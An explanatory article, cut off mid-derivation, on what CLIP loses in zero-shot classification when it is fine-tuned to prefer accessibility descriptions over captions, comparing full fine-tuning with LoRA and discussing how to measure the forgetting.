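# What a Vision-Language Model Loses When It Is Fine-Tuned for One New Preference

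## CLIP and the preference for descriptions over captions

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Some of these models write text about a picture. Others, such as CLIP, score how well a text fits a picture. Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Sometimes they do this to teach the model a preference, which is a rule about which of two acceptable outputs it should score higher. This often makes the model worse at some tasks unrelated to the preference.

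In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP to give higher scores to texts that describe an image than to captions that comment on it. Blind and low-vision readers depend on descriptions, which screen readers speak aloud. A model that could tell a description from a caption would be a step towards rating image descriptions automatically.

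### How CLIP matches images with texts

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/32, the version that Zur and colleagues fine-tuned). CLIP compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

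Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. At each training step, the encoders process a batch of N pairs, and the program computes the cosine between every image and every text in the batch. The loss pushes the cosines of the N true pairs up and those of the other N² − N combinations down. It treats the task as multiple choice, where the model must pick the right text out of N for each image and the right image out of N for each text. The loss for each choice is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

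CLIP's developers first tried training a network to predict the exact words beside each image, but it learned slowly. One difficulty was the variety of the texts, since web pages surround pictures with descriptions, comments and other related writing. Matching whole texts to images is an easier problem. But a comment then counts as a correct match just as a description does, and nothing in CLIP's original training rewards ranking one above the other.

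### One classification, step by step

Because CLIP can match images with texts, it can also do zero-shot classification, which means labelling an image by comparing it with a text for each class, without training on that task. For example, if an image shows a dog and the possible labels are dog, cat and bicycle, CLIP compares the image with a text for each of the three.

First, each label goes into a template, and "A photo of a dog" replaces the bare word. (Radford and colleagues found that the template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large object-recognition test, by 1.3 points. Single words are rare in the training texts, and some are ambiguous: "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete.) The text encoder then embeds the three texts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the program takes three cosines. It multiplies them by a scale factor, which CLIP learned during training and which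 Radford and colleagues capped at 100. A softmax finally turns the scaled values into probabilities: raise e to the power of each value and divide by the sum of the three results. With invented but realistic cosines and a factor of 100, the calculation looks like this:

| Class text | Cosine with the image | Scaled value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 0.881 |
| A photo of a cat | 0.25 | 25 | 0.119 |
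| A photo of a bicycle | 0.18 | 18 | 0.0001 |

The label is "dog", with 88% probability, but its cosine is only 0.02 higher than the runner-up's. If further training lowered the first cosine by 0.03 and left the other two unchanged, the label would become "cat". Training for any purpose can therefore change labels by moving the embeddings slightly.

With this procedure, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-50, a standard supervised network trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

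### CLIPScore and what it leaves out

The same cosine can serve as a grade for a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed this formula, where v is the embedding of the image and c that of the text:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the cosines, which in practice ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, to the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30, for example, becomes a score of 0.75. CLIPScore is attractive because it needs no reference texts. Older metrics compare a candidate with several sentences that people have written for the same picture, which are expensive to collect. Even without them, CLIPScore agreed with human raters better than the older metrics did on a standard set of expert ratings of literal image descriptions.

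CLIPScore takes one image and one text as input, with no information about the reader, the page where the image appears or the text's purpose there. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) asked sixteen blind or low-vision people to rate 68 image descriptions, each placed in a Wikipedia article. CLIPScore did well at telling whether a text belonged to an image, averaging 0.73 for the true pairs and 0.43 when the researchers shuffled texts and images. Among the true descriptions, though, it had no significant correlation with how useful the participants found them (0.08 for overall quality), or with sighted raters' judgements. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect of a model whose training rewarded only compatibility between image and text.

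CLIP doesn't account for the article an image appears in or for whether a text is meant to describe the image or caption it, and fine-tuning alone can address only the second problem. A description of a gazebo in a park suits the Wikipedia article on gazebos but is of little help in the article on sculpture, even if the photograph is the same and a sculpture stands in the foreground. A function of the image and the text alone must give that description the same score in both articles, however the model is retrained. Kreiss and colleagues had to add the article's text to the formula, which raised the correlation with blind and low-vision readers' overall ratings from 0.08 to 0.20. Descriptions and captions, however, usually contain different kinds of words, so a model can in principle learn to score them differently without any new input. *ContextRef* (2023), a benchmark that compares metrics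 of this kind with human preferences, offers some independent support for trying this, reporting that careful fine-tuning can make such metrics much more successful.

### Descriptions, captions and the Concadia dataset

A description replaces an image for someone who cannot see it, while a caption adds information for someone who can. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a photograph from the Wikipedia article on bananas. The description identifies it as a grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas. The caption states that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety on the world market. Both are true, but a blind reader who hears only the caption learns almost nothing about what the picture shows.

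Whether a description or a caption is better depends on the goal. The researchers showed 277 participants images beside human-written and machine-generated texts, and asked how useful each text would be for imagining the picture and how much it told them that the picture could not. Descriptions did better on the first question and captions on the second. Favoring one over the other is therefore a preference in the sense used here, not a matter of correcting errors.

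Wikipedia is a convenient source of such pairs because editors can write both kinds of text for one image. The caption appears under the picture, and the description goes in the "alt" field of the page's code, which screen readers use. From a sample of 10,000 articles, Kreiss and colleagues estimated that about 91% of images have a caption and only 6% have anything in the alt field, including useless entries such as the words "alt text". They collected the images that had both, removed fillers and bare file names, and kept the paragraph that follows each image as context. The dataset, Concadia, contains 96,918 images from 41,143 articles, split into 77,534 for training, 9,693 for validation and 9,691 for testing.

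Descriptions average 14.5 words and captions 12.8. Descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, and their frequent word pairs include "white shirt" and "baseball cap". Captions contain more proper nouns, such as "San Francisco" and "Tour de France". But the two overlap a lot. One photograph's description mentions Jimi Hendrix, the black-and-white film and his Fender guitar, while its caption gives his name, the venue and the date, so a rule that treats any text with a name as a caption would fail on it. The labels also depend on where an editor put the text, and nobody checked whether each alt text was useful to a blind reader. A model that fits Concadia perfectly has learned what Wikipedia's alt texts look like, which is probably close to what a blind reader needs, but not identical.

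Zur and colleagues used these pairs to test CLIP before any fine-tuning. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred output (here, the description) higher. Pretrained CLIP reached 49.4%, about chance level.

In an earlier test, Hessel and colleagues compared plain descriptions with comments that people had written in a given mood, such as "dramatic" or "sympathetic", and CLIPScore favoured the descriptions 80% of the time. The figure is closer to 50% here probably because a Wikipedia caption often names something visible, whereas a mood gives the image encoder little to match. CLIP can recognise some famous faces (in a test on news photographs, CLIPScore confidently identified Muhammad Ali), and a name that fits the picture can raise the caption's score as much as an adjective raises the description's. A figure near 50% therefore means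 that the description and the caption each score higher about equally often, though their scores may differ on any given image.

### What the fine-tuning has to change

Write s(x, t) for the score that CLIP gives to image x and text t. For a description d, a caption c and an unrelated text u, the goal is

s(x, d) > s(x, c) > s(x, u)

Pretrained CLIP violates the first inequality about half the time. It already mostly satisfies the second, since it was trained to tell related texts from unrelated ones. The update should therefore change the order of two relevant texts while still ranking relevant texts above irrelevant ones. Zur and colleagues state both goals, but their simplest training method enforces only the first.

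They call that method the behavioural objective, because it is a loss that looks only at the model's scores for the preferred and dispreferred outputs. (Their alternative trains on the model's internal activations.) For each image it takes the caption's score and the description's score and applies a cross-entropy whose right answer is the description:

L = CE([s(x, c), s(x, d)], [0, 1]) = log(1 + e^(s(x, c) − s(x, d)))

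With scaled scores, as in the dog example, the loss is 2.13 if the caption scores 31 and the description 29. It falls to 0.13 if training swaps the two scores, and it is 0.69 if they are equal. The loss never quite reaches zero, so some pressure to widen the gap remains even after the description scores higher.

The second form of the equation shows that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose both drop by 20 points, to 9 for the caption and 11 for the description. The loss is still 0.13, although an unrelated text with a score of 15 would now outrank both. Or suppose the model learns to add a bonus to any text written in the style of an alt text, whatever the image shows. It would do very well on Concadia's pairs, but it might also rank a description of some other photograph above the correct caption of this one. CLIP's original training would have penalized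 both outcomes because it compared each image with thousands of wrong texts, whereas the behavioural objective includes none.

### Which weights may move

The loss determines what training rewards. Choosing which of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change is a separate decision.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Training starts from the pretrained values and follows the gradient of the new loss, with no limit on how far the weights can move. ViT-B/32 has about 150 million weights, all of which are also involved in everything else the model does.

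LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A linear layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With LoRA the layer computes

Wx + W'x

where W stays fixed and only W' learns. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who introduced the method, write W' as a product BA of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits the correction to at most r independent directions. For a matrix of 512 by 512, the width of the text encoder in CLIP's base size, full fine-tuning adjusts 262,144 numbers. At rank 64, which Zur and colleagues chose for the behavioural objective after a search, LoRA adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so the first training step begins from exactly the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage when adapting very large language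 models, and any protection of old abilities is a side effect of the design.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers have known about it since the late 1980s, when small networks lost what they had learned as soon as they were trained on a second set of examples. CLIP's earlier abilities include recognising dogs, dishes and vehicles from a class name alone. The behavioural objective contains no class names, and its value can keep falling while those abilities decline, so anyone who fine-tunes CLIP this way has to test for the damage separately.

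## How to measure what the new preference costs

The simplest way to check for damage is to test the model on the same transfer tasks (tasks unrelated to the preference) before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores. Zur and colleagues did this with three tasks and reported each result. They also combined the results with preference accuracy into one number, which they used to choose which version of each model to report. That number is a poor summary of the damage, because a model that has lost most of its ability to classify images gets almost the same value as one that has kept most of it.

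### From three tests to a transfer score

The transfer tasks were zero-shot classification on Food101 (101 kinds of food), CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small pictures) and ImageNet (1,000 categories). Zur and colleagues took them from CLIP's original evaluation suite and chose ones that pretrained CLIP does well on, so losses are easy to see.

Each task was scored by macro-averaged F1. For each class, precision P is the share of pictures given its label that belong to it, and recall R is the share of its pictures that get the label. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), and the macro average gives every class equal weight. Suppose a test has ten pictures each of dogs, cats and bicycles, and a model gets every dog and bicycle right but labels eight of the cats as dogs. Its accuracy is 22 out of 30, or 73%. The F1 values are 0.71 for dogs, 0.33 for cats and 1 for bicycles, which average 0.68.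 An overused label usually lowers macro-averaged F1 more than accuracy, which is useful here because fine-tuning can move one class text closer to every image.

The recovery percentage is the fine-tuned model's score on a transfer task divided by the pretrained model's score. The transfer score is the average recovery percentage over the three tasks. For the behavioural objective, the results are as follows (all in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs):

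| Measure | Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 49.4 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 90.3 ± 0.7 |
| Food101, F1 | 76.4 | 27.8 ± 25.0 | 64.4 ± 8.3 |
| ImageNet, F1 | 53.6 | 14.6 ± 13.5 | 42.2 ± 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, F1 | 61.5 | 30.9 ± 25.0 | 55.6 ± 2.5 |
| Food101, recovery | 100 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, recovery | 100 | 27.2 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100, recovery | 100 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
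| Transfer score | 100 | 38.0 | 84.5 |

The model learned the preference equally well with both methods, but full fine-tuning cut its average performance on the transfer tasks by more than 60%, while LoRA cut it by about 15%.

Dividing by the pretrained score makes tasks of different difficulty comparable. After LoRA fine-tuning, CLIP's score fell about as many points on ImageNet (11.4) as on Food101 (12.0), but the ImageNet loss is proportionally larger because CLIP's pretrained score was lower there. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses nearly the same measure for networks that learn a series of tasks. It defines forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of the later score on a task to the score right after the network learned it.

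The ratio has no correction for guessing. This hardly matters with 100 classes or more, since random labels would be right at most 1% of the time. It matters a lot in a two-class test such as PCam, where the model must tell whether a tissue image contains tumour cells. In tests for *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026), pretrained ViT-B/32 got 62.3% of these images right. A fine-tuned model that guessed at random would get 50% right and still have a recovery percentage of 80%.

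The intervals matter as much as the averages. Runs differ only in their random seed, which fixes choices such as the order of the training examples. Under full fine-tuning, the interval for Food101 is 3 to 53, which implies a standard deviation of at least 20 points between runs. A researcher who trained only once could have found moderate damage or a near-total collapse, and could not have told which to expect from preference accuracy, since it barely varied. LoRA's entire interval is above full fine-tuning's on Food101 and ImageNet, though only by about 3 and 7 points respectively. On CIFAR-100 the two overlap slightly.

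Averaging over seeds can also hide damage that affects a different task in each run. If one run keeps 20% of its Food101 score and 80% of its CIFAR-100 score, and a second run does the reverse, both tasks average 50% even though each run has a task at 20%. For this reason, *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) takes the worst result within each run and then averages those results.

### What the selection score hides

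Training on Concadia converged quickly. With LoRA, however, performance on the transfer tasks seemed to recover if training went on, so Zur and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), well past convergence. They then had to choose one training step from each run to report, and they took the one with the highest value of

α × preference accuracy + (1 − α) × transfer score

They set α to 0.9 by hand. For full fine-tuning, the averages in the table give 0.9 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.380 = 0.849. The same calculation for the other models, and for a weight of 0.5, gives:

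| Model | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 0.545 | 0.747 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.640 |
| LoRA | 0.897 | 0.874 |

At α = 0.9, the formula's scores for the two fine-tuned models differ by only 0.05, although their transfer scores differ by 46 points, because one point of preference accuracy counts as much as nine points of transfer score. If LoRA's preference accuracy had been 84% instead of 90%, it would have ranked below the collapsed model.

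At α = 0.5 the gap grows to 0.23, and full fine-tuning falls below the original CLIP model. Their ranking reverses at an α of about 0.6, so whether full fine-tuning improved the model depends on the choice of α.

Zur and colleagues chose a high α because lower values led to poor preference accuracy. At α = 0.5, an early training step with 80% preference accuracy and a transfer score of 95% would get 0.875, slightly more than the finished LoRA model, but someone who wants a model that reliably prefers descriptions wouldn't choose the earlier one. Zur and colleagues also published the separate scores and called full fine-tuning "not viable", so they didn't hide the damage from readers. But anyone who uses the formula to compare methods and reports only its value will miss most of the damage.

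### Comparing methods at the same preference accuracy

A trade-off curve avoids having to pick a weight. Each saved version of a model is a point, with preference accuracy on one axis and transfer score on the other, and the points from one training run form a curve. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is better for any α. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much preference accuracy the user needs. Choosing an α selects the point on the curve beyond which gaining one more point of preference accuracy lowers the transfer score by more than α / (1 − α) points. That limit is nine points at α = 0.9 and one at α = 0.5.

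Zur and colleagues plotted such curves. They put the best trade-off for LoRA with the behavioural objective at about 90% preference accuracy and an 80% transfer score. The averages in their table imply a transfer score a little higher, at 84.5%.

The shape of the curve can matter more than any single point on it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, a small single-author study, trained CLIP to classify satellite images from a dataset called EuroSAT, and measured how much of its CIFAR-100 accuracy remained. The target there is a new classification task, not a preference, but the trade-off is of the same kind:

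| What Xia trained | EuroSAT accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Last block of the image encoder | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% |

Full fine-tuning scores 2 points higher than LoRA on new-task accuracy but 45 points lower on retention. A comparison of only the best accuracy on the new task would favour full fine-tuning.

If a full curve is impractical, the next best option is to compare methods at equal preference accuracy. Zur and colleagues' two behavioural results allow this because their preference accuracies differ by only 0.2 points. Ghiasvand and colleagues provide another such pair. They trained CLIP to reproduce a larger vision-language model's judgements of image similarity, and measured success by the correlation between the two models' similarity ratings on new pairs. Using dog pictures, they trained one version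 with a penalty for departing from CLIP's original outputs and one without. The correlations were 0.794 and 0.796, so both versions learned the preference about equally well. But average accuracy on twelve zero-shot tests was 62.3% with the penalty and 56.7% without it, compared with 61.8% for the original CLIP.

The same experiments show that comparing how much two methods retain can mislead when they have not learned equally well. A rival method, KUEA, kept all of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy (61.9%), largely by changing almost nothing. Its correlation with the larger model's ratings was 0.286, compared with 0.281 for CLIP without further training. *Forget About It* (2025) recommends reporting how well a model learned each new task because poor learning can pass for good retention. Xia's results on traffic signs have the same problem. LoRA retained 67.2% and full fine-tuning 7.0%, but LoRA's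 accuracy on the signs themselves was 14 points lower.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints without the test tasks

Comparing methods also requires comparable training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In Xia's full fine-tuning on satellite images, retention fell from 55.0% at the smallest rate to 3.7% at the largest. If one method is trained at a high rate and another at a low one, the difference in their retention may come mostly from the rates.

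Zur and colleagues chose the learning rate for full fine-tuning by preference accuracy alone, on separate validation data, and then searched for LoRA settings from there. The chosen rate was 0.0000005, the smallest they tried, so overly large steps are unlikely to explain the collapse. Still, training took about 65,000 updates over ten epochs in batches of 12, and an even lower rate might have preserved more.

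Zur and colleagues chose checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) with a formula that includes the scores on Food101, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the same tasks whose results they report. Picking the best of many checkpoints by their results on a test tends to overstate the model's performance, because some checkpoints do well on that test by luck. The effect is probably small here, since the formula gives the transfer score a weight of only 0.1. It also can't explain the gap between the methods, because both had the same advantage. Full fine-tuning collapsed even though the formula favoured checkpoints with less damage.

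A cleaner procedure would choose the checkpoint by preference accuracy on validation data, or by performance on transfer tasks set aside for that purpose, and then run the reported tests once. Xia chose checkpoints by validation accuracy on the new task. Ghiasvand and colleagues chose their settings on 250 separate dog pictures, without using any reported test scores.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse the conclusion drawn from a training run. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks several CLIP models through eleven stages of training. In one case, a test score was 7.41 before training, 8.05 at the third stage and 6.70 at the end. The best checkpoint therefore shows a gain of 0.64, and the last one a loss of 0.71. Reporting separate figures for the best checkpoint, the final one and the fall between them avoids this ambiguity.

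*TASSO* (2026), a method for teaching CLIP several tasks in sequence, uses a stricter measure called zero-shot degradation. For each task the model has not yet trained on, the measure takes the largest drop from pretrained CLIP's accuracy at any stage, then averages these drops. A drop counts in full even if the model later recovers. This suits a system that people use while it is still training, but for a model released once, how the released checkpoint performs matters more.

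### Prompt wording and the choice of tasks

Zero-shot scores depend on the text that surrounds the class name, so the pretrained and fine-tuned models must get identical prompts. Zur and colleagues put "An image of" before every label. Other groups use different templates and measures, so their scores for the same pretrained model differ. On ImageNet, Zur and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1 of 53.6 for pretrained ViT-B/32, while Ghiasvand and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.5%. Comparing a fine-tuned model from one study with the pretrained model from another could therefore create an apparent loss of about ten points or hide a real one.

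One fixed prompt is not quite enough. Training on Wikipedia's alt texts may change how the model responds to particular wordings, such as "An image of", which resembles the opening of a description. If so, part of the measured loss would come from the template rather than from a weaker ability to recognise food or animals. Repeating the test with several templates would show this. Xia repeated the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning with seven prompts, and LoRA still retained more. Xia also warns against loading a LoRA checkpoint into an evaluation program without the LoRA weights, because the program then tests the pretrained model and retention appears perfect.

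The result also depends on which abilities one tests. Xia's fully fine-tuned satellite model kept 41.2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, 83.6% on Food-101 and 73.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Zur and colleagues' transfer score covers three tasks, a small sample of what CLIP can do, and a different three could have given a noticeably different score.

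Studies from 2025 and 2026 often test more widely. *Mind the Gap* (2025), on teaching CLIP new tasks in sequence, criticises earlier work for neglecting the model's original abilities and proposes testing on independent datasets after training, of which it uses three. After training on CIFAR-100, three of the methods it compares did better on ImageNet than untouched CLIP, the best by 2.85 points, so a recovery percentage can exceed 100. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) uses more datasets, ranging from general object recognition to fine distinctions such as those between aircraft models. Ordinary fine-tuning of a larger CLIP model on the image-text dataset ShareGPT4V lowered its average accuracy by nearly 4%, with the clearest losses on the fine-grained datasets.

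Ghiasvand and colleagues' twelve tests include photographs, sketches, textures, pets, satellite images, facial expressions and medical images. When the researchers trained ViT-B/32 to group dog pictures by breed, using breed labels, its average accuracy across the tests fell from 60.6% to 56.2%. Accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images fell much further, from 50.4% to 38.9%, while accuracy on facial expressions rose from 41.4% to 45.8%. For anyone who needs the model for satellite images, the EuroSAT score is therefore more useful than the average.

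These suites contain only classification tasks, which would miss a general score bonus for texts written in the style of alt text. The behavioural objective does nothing to prevent such a bonus. The class texts all share a template, so each would get roughly the same bonus. An equal addition to every score cancels in the softmax and leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so the recovery percentage could stay near 100 even if the bonus were large.

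Retrieval tests can detect a bias towards one style of text. The model gets an image and many full texts, only one of which belongs to the image, and the score is how often the model ranks the right text first. One could use Concadia's test split to check how often an image's own caption still scores higher than descriptions of other images. Ghiasvand and colleagues added a retrieval test to their classification suite, but it matches images with other images, so it would not detect this bias.

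### Which answers changed

Accuracy before and after training gives only the net change. Suppose a test has 1,000 images and the number of correct labels falls from 620 to 560. The model may have lost 60 correct answers and gained none, or lost 160 and gained 100. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* writes the net change in percentage points as

Δ = 100 × (G − L) / N

where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the size of the test. It reports separately the share of initially correct answers that the model lost. In the example, that share is 10% in the first case and 26% in the second, although Δ is −6 in both. A user who relied on the old model's answers would notice the difference.

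Some changes of this kind are luck. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many, on the assumption that a model without the relevant knowledge guesses evenly among k options. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it, the expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates how many answers were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer afterwards. With four options and 60% accuracy before and after training, the formula gives 5.3% of all questions, enough to distort a small effect. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it gives 0.16%, which is small enough to ignore. However, CLIP doesn't guess evenly, because it confuses classes that look alike. When the cosine similarities for two classes differ by only 0.01, a tiny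 movement of the embeddings can switch the label. Comparing the answers of two CLIP training runs that differ only in their seed would probably be a better guide to how many changes are accidental.

### Lost information or misaligned outputs

A fine-tuned model may mislabel a dog as a cat because the image embedding no longer contains the information that tells them apart, or because the embedding still contains it but the class text embeddings no longer point in the matching direction. Adjusting the text side might fix the second problem, but it can't restore information that the image encoder no longer extracts.

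A linear probe can help to distinguish damage to the image embeddings from a poorer match between images and texts. The researcher freezes the fine-tuned image encoder, computes embeddings for labelled pictures and trains a linear classifier on them, without using the text encoder. A second probe on the pretrained model's embeddings gives the baseline. If zero-shot accuracy has fallen but the probe matches the baseline, the information is still in the image embeddings and the problem is their match with the text embeddings. If both have fallen, the image embeddings have deteriorated. A good probe result is limited evidence, because the probe learns from labels and may use information that zero-shot classification does not.

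Zur and colleagues reported no such probe for their fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much of the collapse on Food101 or ImageNet came from either cause. The experiment with dog pictures by Ghiasvand and colleagues suggests that misalignment can account for a good part of a loss. They tested how well each model could find other pictures of the same breed, for breeds it had not trained on, by comparing only image embeddings. The version without the penalty scored 59.4 and the version with it 60.2, while their zero-shot averages differed by 5.6 points. The image embeddings still separated the breeds well. But the retrieval test covered only dogs, and the zero-shot average covered many kinds of images, from sketches to tissue, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a probe on the same tasks would be.

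Developers can also detect change without labels. Xia compared the pretrained and fine-tuned image encoders by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images relative to one another. A value of 1 means no change. Across 48 training runs, CKA computed on about 200 unlabelled pictures had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the CIFAR-100 accuracy retained. The value after the first of six epochs was equally informative, so a developer could stop a damaging run early. But Xia kept the text encoder frozen, while the fine-tuning on Concadia changed both encoders. Comparing only the image encoders would miss any damage to the text encoder.

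### How far the probabilities have moved

Labels change only when a rival class overtakes the leader, so accuracy can stay constant while the model becomes much less certain. Divergence from the original output distribution captures that movement. For one image, with p the pretrained model's probability for a class and q the fine-tuned model's, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all classes of

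p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. In the earlier dog picture example, pretrained CLIP assigned 88% to "dog" and 12% to "cat". If fine-tuning lowers the cosine for "dog" by 0.01, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The label is still "dog", so accuracy does not change, but the divergence is 0.07. If the cosine falls by 0.03, the label switches to "cat" and the divergence is 0.83.

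KL divergence needs no correct answers, so one can compute it on any pictures, including kinds for which no labelled test exists. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a related idea in theory. It treats a model's behaviour as a probability distribution and defines one form of forgetting as the drift of the model's learned version of the old distribution away from the true one. Divergence is a flawed measure of damage because it rises just as much when the model corrects an old mistake as when it makes a new one. It also depends on the texts over which one computes the probabilities, so divergence computed over class names does not measure changes in the probabilities of full sentences. Developers can use KL divergence as a penalty during training, as Ghiasvand and colleagues did. A low value on the penalised texts is then a direct result of the training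 objective, so independent tests become more important.

### Whether correct answers rest on the right evidence

A model may also keep its accuracy but begin to rely on the wrong part of the picture. For instance, it might recognise a hat from the person wearing it and fail on a hat lying on a table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed two measures for this and applied them to the vision-language models CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP.

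They first compute a heatmap that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score of the correct class, from the network's attention values and their gradients. Then they divide the heatmap's total value inside the object by its total value over the whole picture. If the result is at least 0.5, they count the evidence as valid. An answer can be right or wrong, and its evidence valid or invalid, which gives two ratios:

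- Prediction trustworthiness is the share of correct answers that rest on valid evidence.
- Inference reliability is the share of answers with valid evidence that are correct.

Wang and colleagues compared untouched models with three kinds of fine-tuning on four datasets: ImageNet, Caltech-101 (common objects), Stanford Dogs and CUB (bird species). One kind trains only a linear classifier, one continues with CLIP's original type of loss, and the last is standard fine-tuning. For ViT-B/32, the model that Zur and colleagues used, standard fine-tuning on ImageNet had these effects:

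| Measure | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 76.6% |
| Prediction trustworthiness | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Inference reliability | 61.1% | 79.3% |

After fine-tuning, the model gave more correct answers, but a slightly larger share of them relied on the background. Multiplying accuracy by trustworthiness gives the percentage of all images that the model answered correctly with valid evidence, which rose from 52% to 66%. Correct answers with invalid evidence rose from 6% to 10.5% of all images. Most of the increase in correct answers therefore came from answers with valid evidence, a milder result than the drop in trustworthiness alone suggests.

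Across all models and datasets, trustworthiness averaged 71.3% before fine-tuning and between 64.8% and 68.0% after it. It fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute the eight exceptions to the poor zero-shot accuracy of ALBEF and BLIP on bird species, but that explanation covers only three of them. The other five involve CLIP. In one of these, standard fine-tuning raised ViT-B/32's trustworthiness on birds from 30.6% to 55.4%, although its zero-shot accuracy there was already 52%. The general pattern also held on ImageNet pictures altered by noise, frost or compression, which differ from the pictures used for fine-tuning.

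Inference reliability is less informative because it closely tracks accuracy. On ImageNet, it rose by 18.3 points for ViT-B/32 while accuracy rose by 18.2, and the averages over all settings also move together. Most images had valid evidence to begin with, so accuracy on those images is unlikely to differ much from overall accuracy.

The level of trustworthiness depends on the method used to draw the heatmap. With another method, ViT-B/32 scored 74.8% before fine-tuning instead of 89.4%, though its score still fell afterwards, to 65.8%. For ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, the object's area is a rectangle around it, so some background counts as valid evidence. The linear classifier had the lowest average trustworthiness, at 64.8%, even though training it doesn't change the image encoder. A fall in this measure can therefore come from how the final layer uses the features, even if the features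 themselves are intact.

Wang and colleagues made all these measurements on the tasks for which they had fine-tuned the models. Applying the same measures to the transfer tasks after preference training could show whether a model with a recovery percentage of 90 still identifies food from the food itself or has begun to rely on the plate.

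## Why unrelated abilities suffer, and what limiting weight changes does

In principle, CLIP could learn to prefer descriptions without misclassifying a single extra image. Suppose training only added a term g(t) to each score, and this term depended on the text t but not on the image x:

s'(x, t) = s(x, t) + g(t)

A photograph might have a cosine of 0.30 with its caption and 0.28 with its description. If g is 0.05 for the description and 0 for the caption, the description rises to 0.33 and overtakes the caption. The earlier dog picture had cosines of 0.27 for the dog text and 0.25 for the cat text. If g is equal for both texts, the dog text stays ahead by 0.02, however large g is. The label changes only if g is more than 0.02 higher for the cat text than for the dog text. For example, if g is 0.01 for the dog text and 0.04 for the cat text, the scores become 0.28 and 0.29, and the model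 labels the dog as a cat.

This example uses invented similarities rather than experimental results, but it shows that a model can prefer descriptions and still recognise dogs. The damage therefore comes from how training produces the preference.

In practice, a g that CLIP learned would probably vary with the wording. Concadia's captions contain more proper nouns than its descriptions, so a model could learn to lower the scores of any text that resembles a name. On ImageNet, that might lower the scores for the class "Yorkshire terrier" but not for "school bus".

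CLIP also has no direct way to add a constant to a cosine. A cosine depends only on the directions of the embeddings, so strengthening one component of an embedding weakens the others. Suppose every image embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with some common direction. If a text embedding's cosine with that direction rises from 0.3 to 0.5, this adds 0.10 to the text's cosine with every image. But the rest of the text embedding, which distinguishes one image from another, shrinks by about 9% (from √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954 to √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866). If this happened equally to all class texts, a margin of 0.02 would become 0.018, and the model would assign the same labels with slightly less certainty.

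### What one training step does to other inputs

Training adjusts weights, and every score depends on the same weights. One step on the behavioural objective, for an image x with caption c and description d, changes the weights by

η × p × (∇s(x, d) − ∇s(x, c))

Here η is the learning rate and ∇s is the gradient of a score, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest. The factor p is the probability that the loss's softmax gives to the caption. The same step changes the score of any other image x' and text t' by approximately

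η × p × ∇s(x', t') · (∇s(x, d) − ∇s(x, c))

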